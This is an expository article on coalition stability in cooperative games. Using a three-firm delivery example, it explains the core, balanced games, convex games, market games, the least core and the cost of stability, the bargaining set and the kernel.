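# Coalition stability in cooperative games: the core, the kernel, the nucleolus and the Shapley value

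## Games in which groups can make binding agreements

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make agreements and count on one another to keep them. Examples include partners sharing a profit, towns sharing the cost of a waterworks, parties forming a government and friends deciding who will live with whom. In each case the group gains by working together. The theory deals with how to divide that gain, and in particular which divisions give some members a reason to leave.

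Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes cooperative from non-cooperative game theory by who acts. In non-cooperative theory the actors are individual players, and an agreement counts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that it will be in each player's own interest to keep it when the time comes. In cooperative theory the actors are coalitions. A *coalition* is any non-empty set of players, including a single player and the set N of all players, called the *grand coalition*.

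Cooperative game theory makes a strong assumption about enforcement. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, suppose that any set of players can form a coalition and enter a binding agreement that yields its members some amount of profit. If two firms plan to share a warehouse, a non-cooperative analyst would have to check whether the first firm will keep paying its half of the rent once its goods are inside. A cooperative analyst assumes that a court will uphold the contract and analyses its terms. This assumption suits partners under commercial law better than it suits states, which often have no court that can compel them. The players still have conflicting interests, because until they sign, each is free to sign with somebody else, and a player with better offers elsewhere can ask for more.

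### From moves to worths

The theory dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published its founding book. The fullest description of a game is a tree of moves that records who moves when, what each player knows at that moment, and what everyone receives at the end of each path. A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing through such a tree. The strategic form of a game leaves out the timing and the information, and keeps only the strategies and the payoffs they lead to. The *coalitional form* that von Neumann and Morgenstern used, also known as the characteristic function form, leaves out the strategies as well and records only what each group of players can get.

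The first chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, begins with the idea that a solution should give each participant a rule of conduct for every situation that could arise. This set of rules would be enormous. But they also assumed that everyone wants only money, which is infinitely divisible and freely transferable. Under that assumption, a single number, the amount a participant can get by behaving rationally, summarizes that participant's whole set of rules. They treated this amount as a minimum because other participants' mistakes can only increase it.

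The same reduction works for a group. Let the members of a coalition S coordinate their strategies as if they were one player, and let everybody outside S do the same on the other side. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, write the resulting number as

v(S) = max min Σ hᵢ,

where the sum runs over the payoffs hᵢ of the members of S, the maximum over everything that S can jointly do, and the minimum over everything that the outsiders can jointly do in reply. The number v(S) is the *worth* of S: the total that S can secure by itself, whatever the other players do.

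A vote in which three players choose by majority between two options, x and y, shows how to calculate a coalition's worth. Players 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at 0, while player 3 values x at 0 and y at 15. Players 1 and 2 can impose x, so their worth is 20. Players 1 and 3 can impose either option. They would get 10 in total from x and 15 from y, so their worth is 15. Players 2 and 3 also have a worth of 15, for the same reason. Each single player has a worth of 0 because the other two can outvote them. All three together do best with x, so their worth is 20.

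Von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned the assumption that the outsiders do their worst. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray quotes their admission that the outsiders' wish to harm S is "by no means obvious" and their remark that the real justification would have to come from success in examples. Many later authors start from the worths and assume that nobody outside a coalition can change what it can get.

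The coalitional form leaves out detail, which can make a game easier to understand. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, describes a parliament in which a law needs 50 votes and three parties hold 12, 38 and 49. No party can pass a law alone and any two can, so if winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the three parties are in exactly the same position, although the largest looks by far the strongest. The coalitional form omits the seat counts and, less helpfully, any advantage a party might have from speaking first. Serrano defends such omissions because non-cooperative predictions can be highly sensitive to these details, and conclusions that do not depend on them are worth having. The coalitional form leaves out time as well as strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described their theory as "thoroughly static" and judged that a theory of movement could wait until the static one was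 well understood.

### Why the grand coalition comes first

Kalai gives another example in which three towns, E, W and S, need water purification plants. Building alone would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars, respectively. A joint plant would cost 40 million for E and W, 60 million for E and S, 80 million for W and S, and 80 million for all three. The worth of a coalition is what its members save by building together. In millions, E and W save 20 + 30 − 40 = 10, E and S save 10, W and S save nothing, and the three together save 20.

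In this game two separate groups never lose by merging. Game theorists call the property *superadditivity*: for any two coalitions S and T with no member in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The usual reason to expect superadditivity is that a merged group can always act as two separate groups. W and S gain nothing from a joint plant, but they can build separately, so forming a coalition leaves them no worse off.

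If all the players in a superadditive game are split into separate groups, merging the groups one at a time never lowers the sum of their worths, so that sum is at most v(N). Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory* gives this argument. Whatever smaller groups the players might form, some division of v(N) therefore gives everyone at least as much. This is why most of the theory skips the question of which coalitions form and starts with how to divide v(N).

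A weaker condition, cohesiveness, would be enough for that step. In *Cooperative Games*, Manea (2017) calls a game cohesive if, however the players are split up, the grand coalition has an outcome at least as good for all of them. Superadditivity implies cohesiveness, and Manea notes that the standard solutions have an attractive interpretation only for cohesive games.

Superadditivity can fail. Ray gives the example of matching models, in which a group of a certain size works as one team and its output depends on its members' abilities. Two good teams of surgeons at one operating table may well do less than they did apart. If the merged group can still work at two tables, superadditivity holds again. Whether it holds therefore depends largely on what merging allows people to do, which the modeller has to decide before assigning worths to coalitions.

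Superadditivity alone does not keep the grand coalition together. It guarantees that the players cannot get a larger total by splitting up, but a smaller group can still have reason to leave if its share is less than it could obtain on its own.

### With side payments and without

A coalition's worth is a single number, which assumes that its members can share it in any way they like. Three firms that pool their profits can do this because money can be transferred between them. A game in which members can do this is called a *game with side payments*, or a game with transferable utility (TU).

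Kaneko and Wooders point out that transferable utility combines two separate assumptions. The rules must allow the payments, and each player's utility must have the form "value of the outcome plus money", so that an extra pound is worth the same to a player at any level of wealth and under any outcome. Either can hold without the other. In the vote between x and y, the players might propose to end up with 5, 5 and 10, which they can do by choosing x and having players 1 and 2 each pay 5 to player 3. If the law forbids buying votes, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), even though everyone's utility still has the required form. The second assumption fails where sums are large compared with incomes, since a payment that a rich player hardly notices may change what a poor one wants.

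Suppose four friends are to share two flats, two to a flat. Ann would value living with Ben at 3, and Ben would value living with Ann at 1. Ann cannot transfer any of her enjoyment to Ben, so the pair can reach the payoff list (3, 1), or anything worse for both, but not (2, 2). In a *game without side payments*, also called a game with non-transferable utility (NTU), each coalition S therefore has a set V(S) of payoff lists it can reach. For the four friends together, V(N) contains one list for each of the three ways of pairing them off, along with some inferior ones. The marriage markets that Kalai and Manea describe, in which men and women pair up and care only about their partners, have the same structure. Kalai credits the general formulation to Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*.

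The first kind of game is a special case of the second. Given a worth v(S), let V(S) be the set of all payoff lists for the members of S whose sum is at most v(S). If two firms have a joint worth of 20, their set contains (20, 0), (10, 10), (7, 13) and everything below them. On a graph, the edge of this set is a straight line along which one firm gains exactly what the other gives up. For Ann and Ben, the set is a rectangle with its corner at (3, 1), a shape that no value of v(S) would produce.

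Some cases fall between the straight line and the corner. In these, people can transfer goods to one another, but the rate at which utility passes between them varies. Manea gives an example with two consumers who each have one unit of the same good and whose utility is the square root of the amount they consume. If they split the two units evenly, each has a utility of 1 and the sum is 2. If one takes everything, that consumer has about 1.41 and the other has 0, so the sum is smaller. The edge of V(S) is an arc of a circle, and utility is not transferable even though the good is.

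### Three firms

One small game with side payments can carry most of the ideas. Three firms can run a delivery service in pairs or all together. A firm alone gains nothing. Firms 1 and 2 together can gain 20, firms 1 and 3 can gain 30, and firms 2 and 3 can gain 40. All three together gain M. Writing 12 for the coalition of firms 1 and 2, and so on:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 20, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 40, v(123) = M.

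The game is superadditive as long as M is at least 40. If M = 38, firms 2 and 3 would do better to pair up and leave firm 1 alone, since that arrangement brings in 40.

A *division* is a list x of payoffs, one for each player, that add up to v(N). For any coalition S, x(S) is the total that goes to its members. An *imputation* is a division that gives each player at least what he or she could get alone. With M = 42, (50, −4, −4) is a division but not an imputation, because firms 2 and 3 would each lose 4 when they could get 0 alone. (42, 0, 0) is an imputation, even though firm 1 gets everything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the word *imputation* from economics, where it referred to the distribution of total proceeds among participants.

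To measure how badly a division treats a coalition, subtract what the coalition receives from what it could secure by itself. The result is its *excess*:

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

A positive excess means that the coalition could do better alone, and by how much. A negative one means that it would lose by leaving. At the equal division each firm gets 14 if M = 42 and 16 if M = 48, and the excesses are these:

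| Coalition | Worth | Excess when M = 42 | Excess when M = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single firm | 0 | −14 | −16 |
| 12 | 20 | −8 | −12 |
| 13 | 30 | 2 | −2 |
| 23 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| 123 | M | 0 | 0 |

When M = 42, the equal division gives firms 2 and 3 a total of 28. They could make 40 together, so each could have 20 instead of 14. A coalition *blocks* a division when it can, on its own, give every one of its members more. With side payments, it can do this exactly when its excess is positive, because its members can keep what they had and split the excess. Firms 1 and 3 can also block the equal division, but their excess is small. When M = 48, firms 1 and 3 can no longer block it, but firms 2 and 3 still can, with an excess of 8.

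Changing the division lowers some excesses only by raising others. The payoffs of a coalition S and of everyone outside it add up to v(N), so their two excesses add up to v(S) + v(N∖S) − v(N), whatever the division. For firms 2 and 3 on one side and firm 1 on the other, with M = 42, the sum is 40 + 0 − 42 = −2, so lowering the excess of 23 by one unit raises the excess of firm 1 by one unit. In a superadditive game this sum is never above zero, so a coalition and the rest of the players cannot both have a positive excess. Two overlapping coalitions can, as 13 and 23 do here, and the hard cases come from such overlaps.

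### Predictions and recommendations

A *solution* is a rule that picks out, for every game, one or more of the payoff lists open to the grand coalition, or possibly none. According to Serrano, a solution can be read either as a prediction of what the players are likely to end up with, given the forces at work between them, or as a recommendation to an arbitrator about what they should receive, given principles of fairness or good sense the arbitrator has already accepted. An observer would say that the equal division at M = 42 is unlikely to last while firms 2 and 3 can gain 12 by leaving. An arbitrator might still think it right, or might think that a firm that makes larger gains possible for its partners deserves more.

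Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to predict outcomes by finding "where the equilibrium of forces lies". They said little about principles of distribution, which they regarded as arbitrary. Their own solution, the stable set, is a set of imputations in which none dominates another and every imputation outside the set is dominated by one inside it. Serrano presents the core as the main example of a prediction and the Shapley value as the main example of a recommendation. He acknowledges that authors disagree about these labels and that each solution is easier to understand when it can be justified both as a prediction and as a recommendation.

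Four solutions have received most of the attention since. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. The *kernel* is the set of imputations at which any two players can threaten each other equally, each with the best coalition that excludes the other. A player's threat may be weaker only if that player already gets no more than he or she would alone. The *nucleolus* is the single imputation that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The *Shapley value* gives each player his or her average marginal contribution, which is the amount the player adds to the worth of the group already there, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive.

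## The core: no group can do better on its own

Suppose that any group of players may leave the others, sign a contract of its own and keep what it earns. If a division gives a group less than it could earn alone, all its members can gain by leaving. People who use the core to make predictions conclude that such a division will not last, and that a lasting agreement has to be one that no group can beat. The *core* is the set of divisions x that pass this test:

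x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

A division is in the core when no coalition has a positive excess. Single players count as coalitions, so every division in the core is also an imputation.

The argument doesn't depend on a principle of fairness or on who speaks first. It assumes that the members of any group can find each other and sign agreements freely, which Serrano calls "unfettered coalitional interaction". It also gives only a necessary condition. The core often contains many divisions, and its definition doesn't favour any of them.

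### From final settlements to the core

The idea predates game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) defined a *settlement* as a contract that the parties cannot all agree to change, and a *final settlement* as one that nobody can upset by making a new contract with others in the market. In his simplest case, Robinson Crusoe pays Friday for labour. Many settlements are possible, from one that leaves Friday no better off than if he worked for himself to one that gives Crusoe no gain from the bargain. Edgeworth considered the resulting deadlock the characteristic evil of such contracts and expected people to need arbitration wherever competition was too weak to decide the terms.

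Game theorists rediscovered final settlements in the 1950s. Donald Gillies arrived at the core while studying the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Lloyd Shapley popularized it as a solution in its own right. Serrano dates its entry into game theory to Gillies's 1959 paper, while Cornet and Pintér's *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) also credits Shapley's 1955 paper on markets.

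### The core of the three-firm game

Firms 2 and 3 can make 40 together, so a division in the core must give them at least 40 in total, which leaves firm 1 at most M − 40. By the same reasoning, firm 2 can get at most M − 30 and firm 3 at most M − 20.

| M | Limit for firm 1 | Limit for firm 2 | Limit for firm 3 | Sum of limits | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 36 | Empty |
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 | The single division (5, 15, 25) |
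| 48 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 54 | A triangle with corners (2, 18, 28), (8, 12, 28), (8, 18, 22) |

When M = 42, the firms' limits add up to only 36, so every division of the 42 gives some pair a reason to leave, even though no other arrangement of the firms brings in as much. When M = 48, the limits add up to 54, so the firms must receive 6 less in total than their limits allow. At each corner of the triangle, one firm receives 6 less than its limit and the other two receive theirs in full.

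Each limit in the table is the amount a firm adds to the other two, v(N) − v(N∖i). The same formula gives the limit in any game, because a player who received more would leave the others with less than they could make on their own.

### Balanced families of coalitions

The threshold of 45 is also what the three firms could earn by working in pairs. If each firm splits the year equally between its two possible partners, each pair works together for half the year and earns half its worth, for a total of 10 + 15 + 20 = 45. If the grand coalition earns less than that, it cannot pay every pair at least its worth.

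A family of coalitions is *balanced* if each coalition S in it can be given a positive weight λ(S) so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano suggests reading the weights as fractions of each player's time. Any partition of the players is balanced, with every weight equal to 1, and in a three-player game the three pairs are balanced with weights of one half. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) gives a less regular example with four players, the coalitions 12, 13, 14 and 234 with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the other players, who spend their remaining two thirds together as a trio.

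A *balanced game* is one in which no such time-sharing can outdo the grand coalition:

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced family and its weights.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently proved that a game with side payments has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced.

Half of the proof takes one line. If x is in the core, then

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The first equality holds because each player's payoff enters the sum with a total weight of 1.

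The other half uses linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear total under linear inequalities. The problem is to find the smallest amount of money that would satisfy every coalition, which means minimizing x(N) over payoffs x subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S, including N itself. The minimum, m, cannot be below v(N). If m = v(N), the payoffs that achieve it are in the core. If m is larger, the core is empty.

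Every linear program has a dual, and if either one has an optimum, the other has the same optimal value. The dual here maximizes Σ λ(S) v(S) over weights λ(S) ≥ 0, where the weights of the coalitions containing each player must add up to 1. These are exactly the balanced weights. So m is also the most that the players could earn by dividing their time among coalitions, and the core is non-empty exactly when this time-sharing earns no more than v(N). In the three-firm game with M = 42, both programs have the optimal value 45.

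Only *minimal* balanced families, which contain no smaller balanced family, need to be checked. For three players there are six: the grand coalition by itself, the three single players, three families that each combine a pair with the remaining player, and the three pairs together. In the three-firm game, the grand coalition adds no condition, and the other five require M to be at least 0, 20, 30, 40 and 45. The number of minimal families grows very fast with the number of players. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives 42 for four players, 1,292 for five, 200,214 for six and 132,422,036 for seven.

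With infinitely many players, the theorem also requires that the worths do not fall without limit. Cornet and Pintér derive this version from a theorem in finance. They treat the players as possible states of the world tomorrow and a coalition as a security that pays out in its members' states. Balancedness then corresponds to the absence of arbitrage (a way to gain money today at no cost tomorrow), and a core division corresponds to a consistent set of prices for the states. They also show that the theorem can fail without the extra condition. Suppose a finite coalition is worth the number of its members, and a coalition that lacks only k players is worth −k. The game is balanced, but its core is empty because each player must get at least 1 and the total to share is 0.

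### Finding the core in larger games

If two games with the same players each have a core, so does their sum, because adding an outcome in the core of one to an outcome in the core of the other gives an outcome in the core of the combined game. Partners who can share each of two businesses without anyone leaving can therefore share both at once. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) showed in *On the set of balanced games* that the games that have a core form a cone with flat sides, one for each minimal balanced family other than the grand coalition. Abe and Nakada (2021) found that the games whose Shapley value lies in the core also form a cone.

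The number of coalitions in the binding family affects the size of the core. The three-firm game with M = 45 lies on the side of the cone where the three pairs bind. This family has as many coalitions as there are players, and whenever this happens the core is a single point. If instead only firms 2 and 3 together can earn anything, and they earn 40 with or without firm 1, the binding family has two coalitions, 23 and 1, and the core contains every split of the 40 between firms 2 and 3.

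A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and each gives an inequality, so listing the corners of a core soon becomes impractical as n grows. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025) estimate the core by choosing a direction at random and finding the core division furthest in that direction, which is a corner. They repeat this many times and take the solid spanned by the corners found. In an eight-player game whose core has 1,405 corners, 1,000 repetitions took about two seconds and found 543 corners on average, which recovered 97% of the core's volume. In an eleven-player game, 1,000 repetitions recovered more than 97% of the volume in about six seconds, while listing every corner took roughly ten hours.

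The method can be slow even when the core has few corners. For a ten-player game whose core had only 20, it needed 10,000 repetitions and more than a minute to reach 97%. The estimate always lies inside the true core, so it may wrongly exclude a division near the edge, but it never includes one that some group could block.

### Convex games

A game is *convex* if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it:

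v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ i) − v(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is outside T.

The three-firm game is convex when M is at least 70. Firm 2 adds 40 when it joins firm 3, so convexity requires it to add at least 40 when it joins firms 1 and 3, which can already make 30 together.

Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that convex games always have a core and described its shape. The work appeared in a journal in 1971 as *Cores of Convex Games*. Let the players arrive one at a time and pay each of them the amount that his or her arrival adds. With M = 80, the six possible orders give these payoffs:

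| Order of arrival | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

All six divisions are in the core, and they are its corners.

To see why such payoffs lie in the core of any convex game, take a coalition S and let only its members arrive, in the same order as before. Each member joins a group no larger than before, and so adds no more than when everyone arrives. These contributions add up to v(S), so the members receive at least v(S) in total when everyone arrives. Shapley also proved that the core has no other corners. The Shapley value is the average of these payoffs over all orders, so it lies in the core of a convex game. He also showed that the core of a convex game is its only stable set.

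Conversely, if paying players by order of arrival gives a payoff in the core for every order, the game is convex. Take any two coalitions S and T, and let the players they share arrive first, then the rest of S, then the rest of T. The members of T together receive v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∪ T) − v(S). Since the payoff is in the core, this is at least v(T), and a game is convex when that inequality holds for all S and T. In a game that isn't convex, paying by order of arrival can give a payoff outside the core even when the core is large. With M = 48, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 20, 28), and firms 1 and 3 can block it because they receive 28 but can make 30 together.

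### Markets and competitive prices

Shapley and Shubik asked which games can arise from trade. In their markets, each trader i starts with a bundle aᵢ of divisible goods, and the trader's utility from holding a bundle z is uᵢ(z) plus any money held. The functions uᵢ are concave, which means that the value of an average of two bundles is at least the average of their values. The worth of a coalition is the largest total value its members can reach by exchanging their own goods.

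Every game of this kind has a core, and competitive prices give one of the divisions in it. Let p be prices at which all the traders can buy the bundles bᵢ they like best. Trader i then ends up with

xᵢ = uᵢ(bᵢ) − p·(bᵢ − aᵢ),

the value of the goods less their net cost. Suppose that a coalition S withdraws and shares out its goods as well as it can, so that member i gets yᵢ. Trader i preferred bᵢ at prices p, so xᵢ is at least uᵢ(yᵢ) − p·(yᵢ − aᵢ). When these inequalities are added up over S, the price terms cancel because the members are only exchanging goods among themselves. What remains is x(S) ≥ v(S), so leaving gains them nothing.

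Any group of traders in a market forms a smaller market, so the game among any of its traders also has a core. Shapley and Shubik call games with this property *totally balanced* and proved that every totally balanced game arises from some market. In the market they construct, each player's only good is his or her own time, and each coalition is an activity that earns v(S) when all its members take part fully. The three-firm game is totally balanced when M is at least 45. A game can also have a core when the game among some of its players has none. In one of their examples, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can make 1, a pair that includes player 4 can make nothing, any three players can make 1 and all four can make 2. An equal split of the 2 is in the core. If player 4 leaves, the other three have 1 to share, and every division of it can be blocked by a pair.

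Competitive prices usually give only one point of the core. Edgeworth showed that the core shrinks towards the competitive outcomes as the number of traders grows. A small example illustrates his reasoning. Bakers have one loaf each, cheesemakers have one cheese each, and everyone's utility is the square root of bread times cheese. With one baker and one cheesemaker, the core consists of all splits that give the baker a share t of both goods and the cheesemaker the rest, for any t from 0 to 1. Their utilities are then t and 1 − t.

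Now add a second baker and a second cheesemaker, with the same terms for each pair. Two bakers and one cheesemaker could leave with two loaves and one cheese. They could then reach a total utility of √2, about 1.41, and share it as they like. Under the existing terms they have 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t, so they leave if t is below 0.41. The other cheesemaker, "left out in the cold" in Edgeworth's phrase, has to offer the bakers better terms. Two cheesemakers and one baker impose the opposite limit. With more traders, groups that are more evenly matched can leave, and the limits tighten:

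| Bakers and cheesemakers, each | Baker's share t in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.449 to 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

At a competitive price of one loaf for one cheese, everyone trades half of what they have, and t is one half.

Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf generalized Edgeworth's result in 1963. In Serrano's summary, competitive outcomes always lie in the core, and some group can block any other core outcome once the economy contains enough copies of each trader. In 1964 Robert Aumann modelled an economy with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the outcome, and proved that the core and the competitive outcomes coincide. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, found conditions under which the core of a game with such players is a single outcome, equal to the Shapley value.

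These results give a reason to expect market prices without assuming that someone announces them. But a large number of traders is not enough if each can deal with only one partner at a time. Edgeworth gave the example of masters who each employ one servant and servants who each work for one master. If the same rule applied to bakers and cheesemakers, two bakers and one cheesemaker would gain nothing by leaving, and every t from 0 to 1 would stay in the core however many people traded.

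### When the core is empty

The most obvious difficulty with using the core to predict a division is that the core can be empty, even in ordinary games. In the parliament where any two of three parties can pass a law, a core division must give each pair at least 1, but the three parties have only 1 to share. More generally, when every coalition either wins 1 or gets nothing, the core is empty unless some player is indispensable to winning. If there are indispensable players, every core division gives them everything.

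Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability. On that view, when M = 42, we would expect the three firms to keep changing partners, or to reach an agreement for reasons not reflected in their worths. Other authors have asked how far such a game is from having a nonempty core.

Suppose a coalition loses an amount ε when it leaves. A division x is then safe if x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N, and the *least core* contains the divisions that are safe at the smallest possible ε. With M = 42, the payoffs of the three pairs add up to 84 and their worths to 90. Sharing the total shortfall of 6 equally keeps the largest shortfall of any pair as small as possible, which gives ε = 2 and the division (4, 14, 24). If the core is not empty, ε is zero or negative and the least core lies inside the core. With M = 48, the least core is (6, 16, 26), where each pair gets 2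 more than its worth.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues take the core of the nearest game that has one, measuring nearness by the sum of the squared changes in worth. For the three firms this again gives (4, 14, 24), because each pair's worth falls by the same amount. The reductions can also differ, as in their example of four companies with 100 to share. The worth of companies 1, 2 and 3 together falls from 95 to 84.79, that of companies 3 and 4 together falls from 54 to 45.10, and several other worths stay the same. The resulting core is the single division (22.26, 32.64, 29.89, 15.21). Their algorithm handles 20 players in a few seconds. In their simulations, the core was a single point more often as the number of players grew. They proved that the probability of a single point approaches 1 under a condition on how the nearest games are distributed.

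An outsider could also pay the players to stay together. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, define the *cost of stability* as the smallest payment to the grand coalition, conditional on nobody leaving, that makes the core non-empty. With M = 42, the cost is 45 − 42 = 3. The cost is never more than n times the ε of the least core, a bound of 6 in this game.

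The subsidy can be larger than the grand coalition's own earnings. Bachrach and colleagues proved that in a superadditive game with n players it is at most (√n − 1)·v(N), and that some games come close to this limit. The smallest game of the type they use has seven players and seven winning trios, with each player in three trios and any two trios sharing one member. A coalition earns 1 if it contains a winning trio. For the payoffs to be stable, every winning trio must receive at least 1. Adding up these seven conditions counts each player three times, so the payoffs must total at least 7/3. The grand coalition earns 1, so the outsider has to add at least 4/3.

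The least core and the cost of stability both measure how close an unstable game is to a stable one, but neither makes the original division safe from groups that can leave freely. The least core relies on a penalty for leaving, and the cost of stability relies on an outsider with the money and a reason to spend it.

### The glove market

The other common complaint is that the core can be harsh. For example, one person owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing. The left-glove owner can make 1 with either of the others, and all three together also make 1. If one right-glove owner received anything, the other two people would have less than 1 between them and could do better by selling a pair themselves. The core therefore gives the whole 1 to the left-glove owner, even though nobody could sell a pair without a right glove.

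Small changes in the number of gloves can also change the core greatly. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves, every right-glove owner gets nothing. With one fewer right glove, the numbers are equal, and the core allows any price for a right glove from 0 to 1, as long as it is the same for all. With two fewer, the right-glove owners get the full value of every pair.

Defenders of the core can answer that competition works this way. Suppose the left-glove owner agrees to pay one right-glove owner 0.3. The other right-glove owner gets nothing and would accept 0.1, so the left-glove owner and the excluded owner both gain from a new deal. Either right-glove owner can undercut any positive payment to the other. The result may be unfair, but the core is a forecast of what people will do when they are free to switch partners, and an arbitrator need not follow it.

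The swings in large markets occur only if leaving is free. Suppose instead that each person who joins a breakaway group loses a small amount c. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right gloves, let every right-glove owner get r and let the left-glove owners share the rest equally. One owner of each kind then has 1 − r/1,000 between them. Leaving would earn them 1 − 2c, so they stay if r is at most 2,000c. If c is a two-thousandth of the price of a pair, any r that leaves the left-glove owners with something is safe, and the extra glove hardly matters. In the three-person market the same cost would protect only a tiny payment, so this answers only the complaint about large markets.

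Edgeworth's discussion of trade unions suggests another answer for the small market. He argued that people who combine widen the range of final settlements, adding ones more favourable to themselves. If the two right-glove owners agree to sell only together, they face the left-glove owner as one party, and the core contains every split of the 1 between the two sides. They may still end up with nothing, but competition no longer forces them to. Cooperative theory allows such binding contracts. Yet in the original game their coalition is worth 0, because they can earn nothing without a left glove, and the core does not take into account their power to hold out together.

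## The bargaining set and the kernel: threats that can be answered

The core excludes any division that some coalition could improve on by leaving, so when M = 42 it is empty. But the gain from leaving may not last. If firm 3 drops firm 1 for a better deal with firm 2, firm 1 may be able to win firm 2 back. In *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games*, Aumann and Maschler (1964) proposed counting a threat to leave only if the threatened player cannot answer it.

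### Objections and counter-objections

Let x be an imputation and i and j two players. An *objection* of i against j is a coalition S that contains i but not j, with a division of v(S) that gives i more than x does and every other member at least as much as x does. A *counter-objection* of j is a coalition T that contains j but not i, with a division of v(T) that gives every member at least as much as x does, and members who also belong to S at least as much as i offered them. An objection is *justified* if it has no counter-objection. The *bargaining set* is the set of imputations at which no player has a justified objection against another.

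An objection is a claim on another player's share. In Maschler, Solan and Zamir's *The bargaining set*, player i argues, by threatening to leave, that player j should hand over some money. Player j can refuse if j has a counter-objection.

Suppose the three firms have 42 to share and are considering the split (9, 14, 19). Firm 3 objects to firm 1 because it could make 40 with firm 2, give firm 2 the same 14 and keep 26. Firm 1 can answer only with a coalition that excludes firm 3. Alone it makes nothing. With firm 2 it makes 20, but it would need 23 to match firm 3's offer of 14 and keep its own payoff of 9. Firm 1 has no answer, so (9, 14, 19) is not in the bargaining set.

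At (4, 14, 24), firms 2 and 3 together receive 38 and could make 40 on their own. Firm 3 can object to firm 1 by offering firm 2, say, 15 instead of 14 and keeping 25. Now firm 1 can match the 15 and have 5 left from the 20 it makes with firm 2, which is more than its 4. It can match any other offer too, since firm 3 must keep more than 24 and so offers firm 2 less than 16. Every pair of firms would gain exactly 2 by leaving, so the firms can answer every other objection in the same way.

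No other division of the 42 is in the bargaining set. When firm i objects to firm j with the help of firm k, it can offer k almost the whole excess of the pair ik. Firm j can match this only if the pair jk has an excess at least as large. Since this holds for every choice of i, j and k, if one pair has a positive excess, all three pairs must have the same excess. The three excesses add up to 6, so each must be 2, as in the least core. This argument doesn't cover divisions that give a firm nothing, because that firm can answer any objection by working alone. But at every such division the firm has a justified objection of its own, so these divisions are not in the bargaining set either. With M = 48 the excesses add up to −6, so they cannot all be positive, and the bargaining set is the same as the core.

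Davis and Maschler, in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games* (1963), defined the bargaining set for any division of the players into groups, where each group shares only its own worth. If firms 2 and 3 form a pair and leave out firm 1, the only stable split of their 40 is 15 and 25. Firms 1 and 2 would split their 20 into 5 and 15, and firms 1 and 3 would split their 30 into 5 and 25, so each firm gets the same amount whichever partner it has. In the grand coalition with M = 42, each firm gets 1 less. Firms 2 and 3 would therefore both prefer to form a pair, and the bargaining set does not explain why they would work with firm 1, because it applies only once a group has formed.

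The bargaining set can also be very large. With two players, there is no third party to join, and the only possible threat is to work alone. No imputation gives either player a reason to do that, so the bargaining set contains every imputation. It does not resolve the deadlock between Crusoe and Friday that Edgeworth described.

Another doubt is that a counter-objection may itself be open to an answer. Firm 1's new deal with firm 2 is as open to a better offer as firm 3's was. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) describes a later version, the consistent bargaining set, in which a counter-objection defeats an objection only if it is itself justified, and the same test applies to each further reply until none is possible. This version builds on work by Andreu Mas-Colell, and in it whole coalitions, rather than single players, object to one another.

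### The kernel

The *kernel* comes from Davis and Maschler (1965), in *The kernel of a cooperative game*. It replaces the exchange of offers with a single number for each ordered pair of players. The *surplus* of player k over player l at x is the largest excess of any coalition that contains k and not l:

s(k, l) = max e(S, x) over all S with k in S and l outside S.

This is the most that k could gain by leaving without l's consent, if k's new partners were content with what they already had. If it is negative, its size is the least that k would lose. An imputation is in the kernel if s(k, l) = s(l, k) for every pair of players, except that s(k, l) may be larger if l gets only what he or she would make alone, since k's threat cannot push l any lower. The *prekernel* requires equal surpluses without exception, and it considers all divisions, not only imputations.

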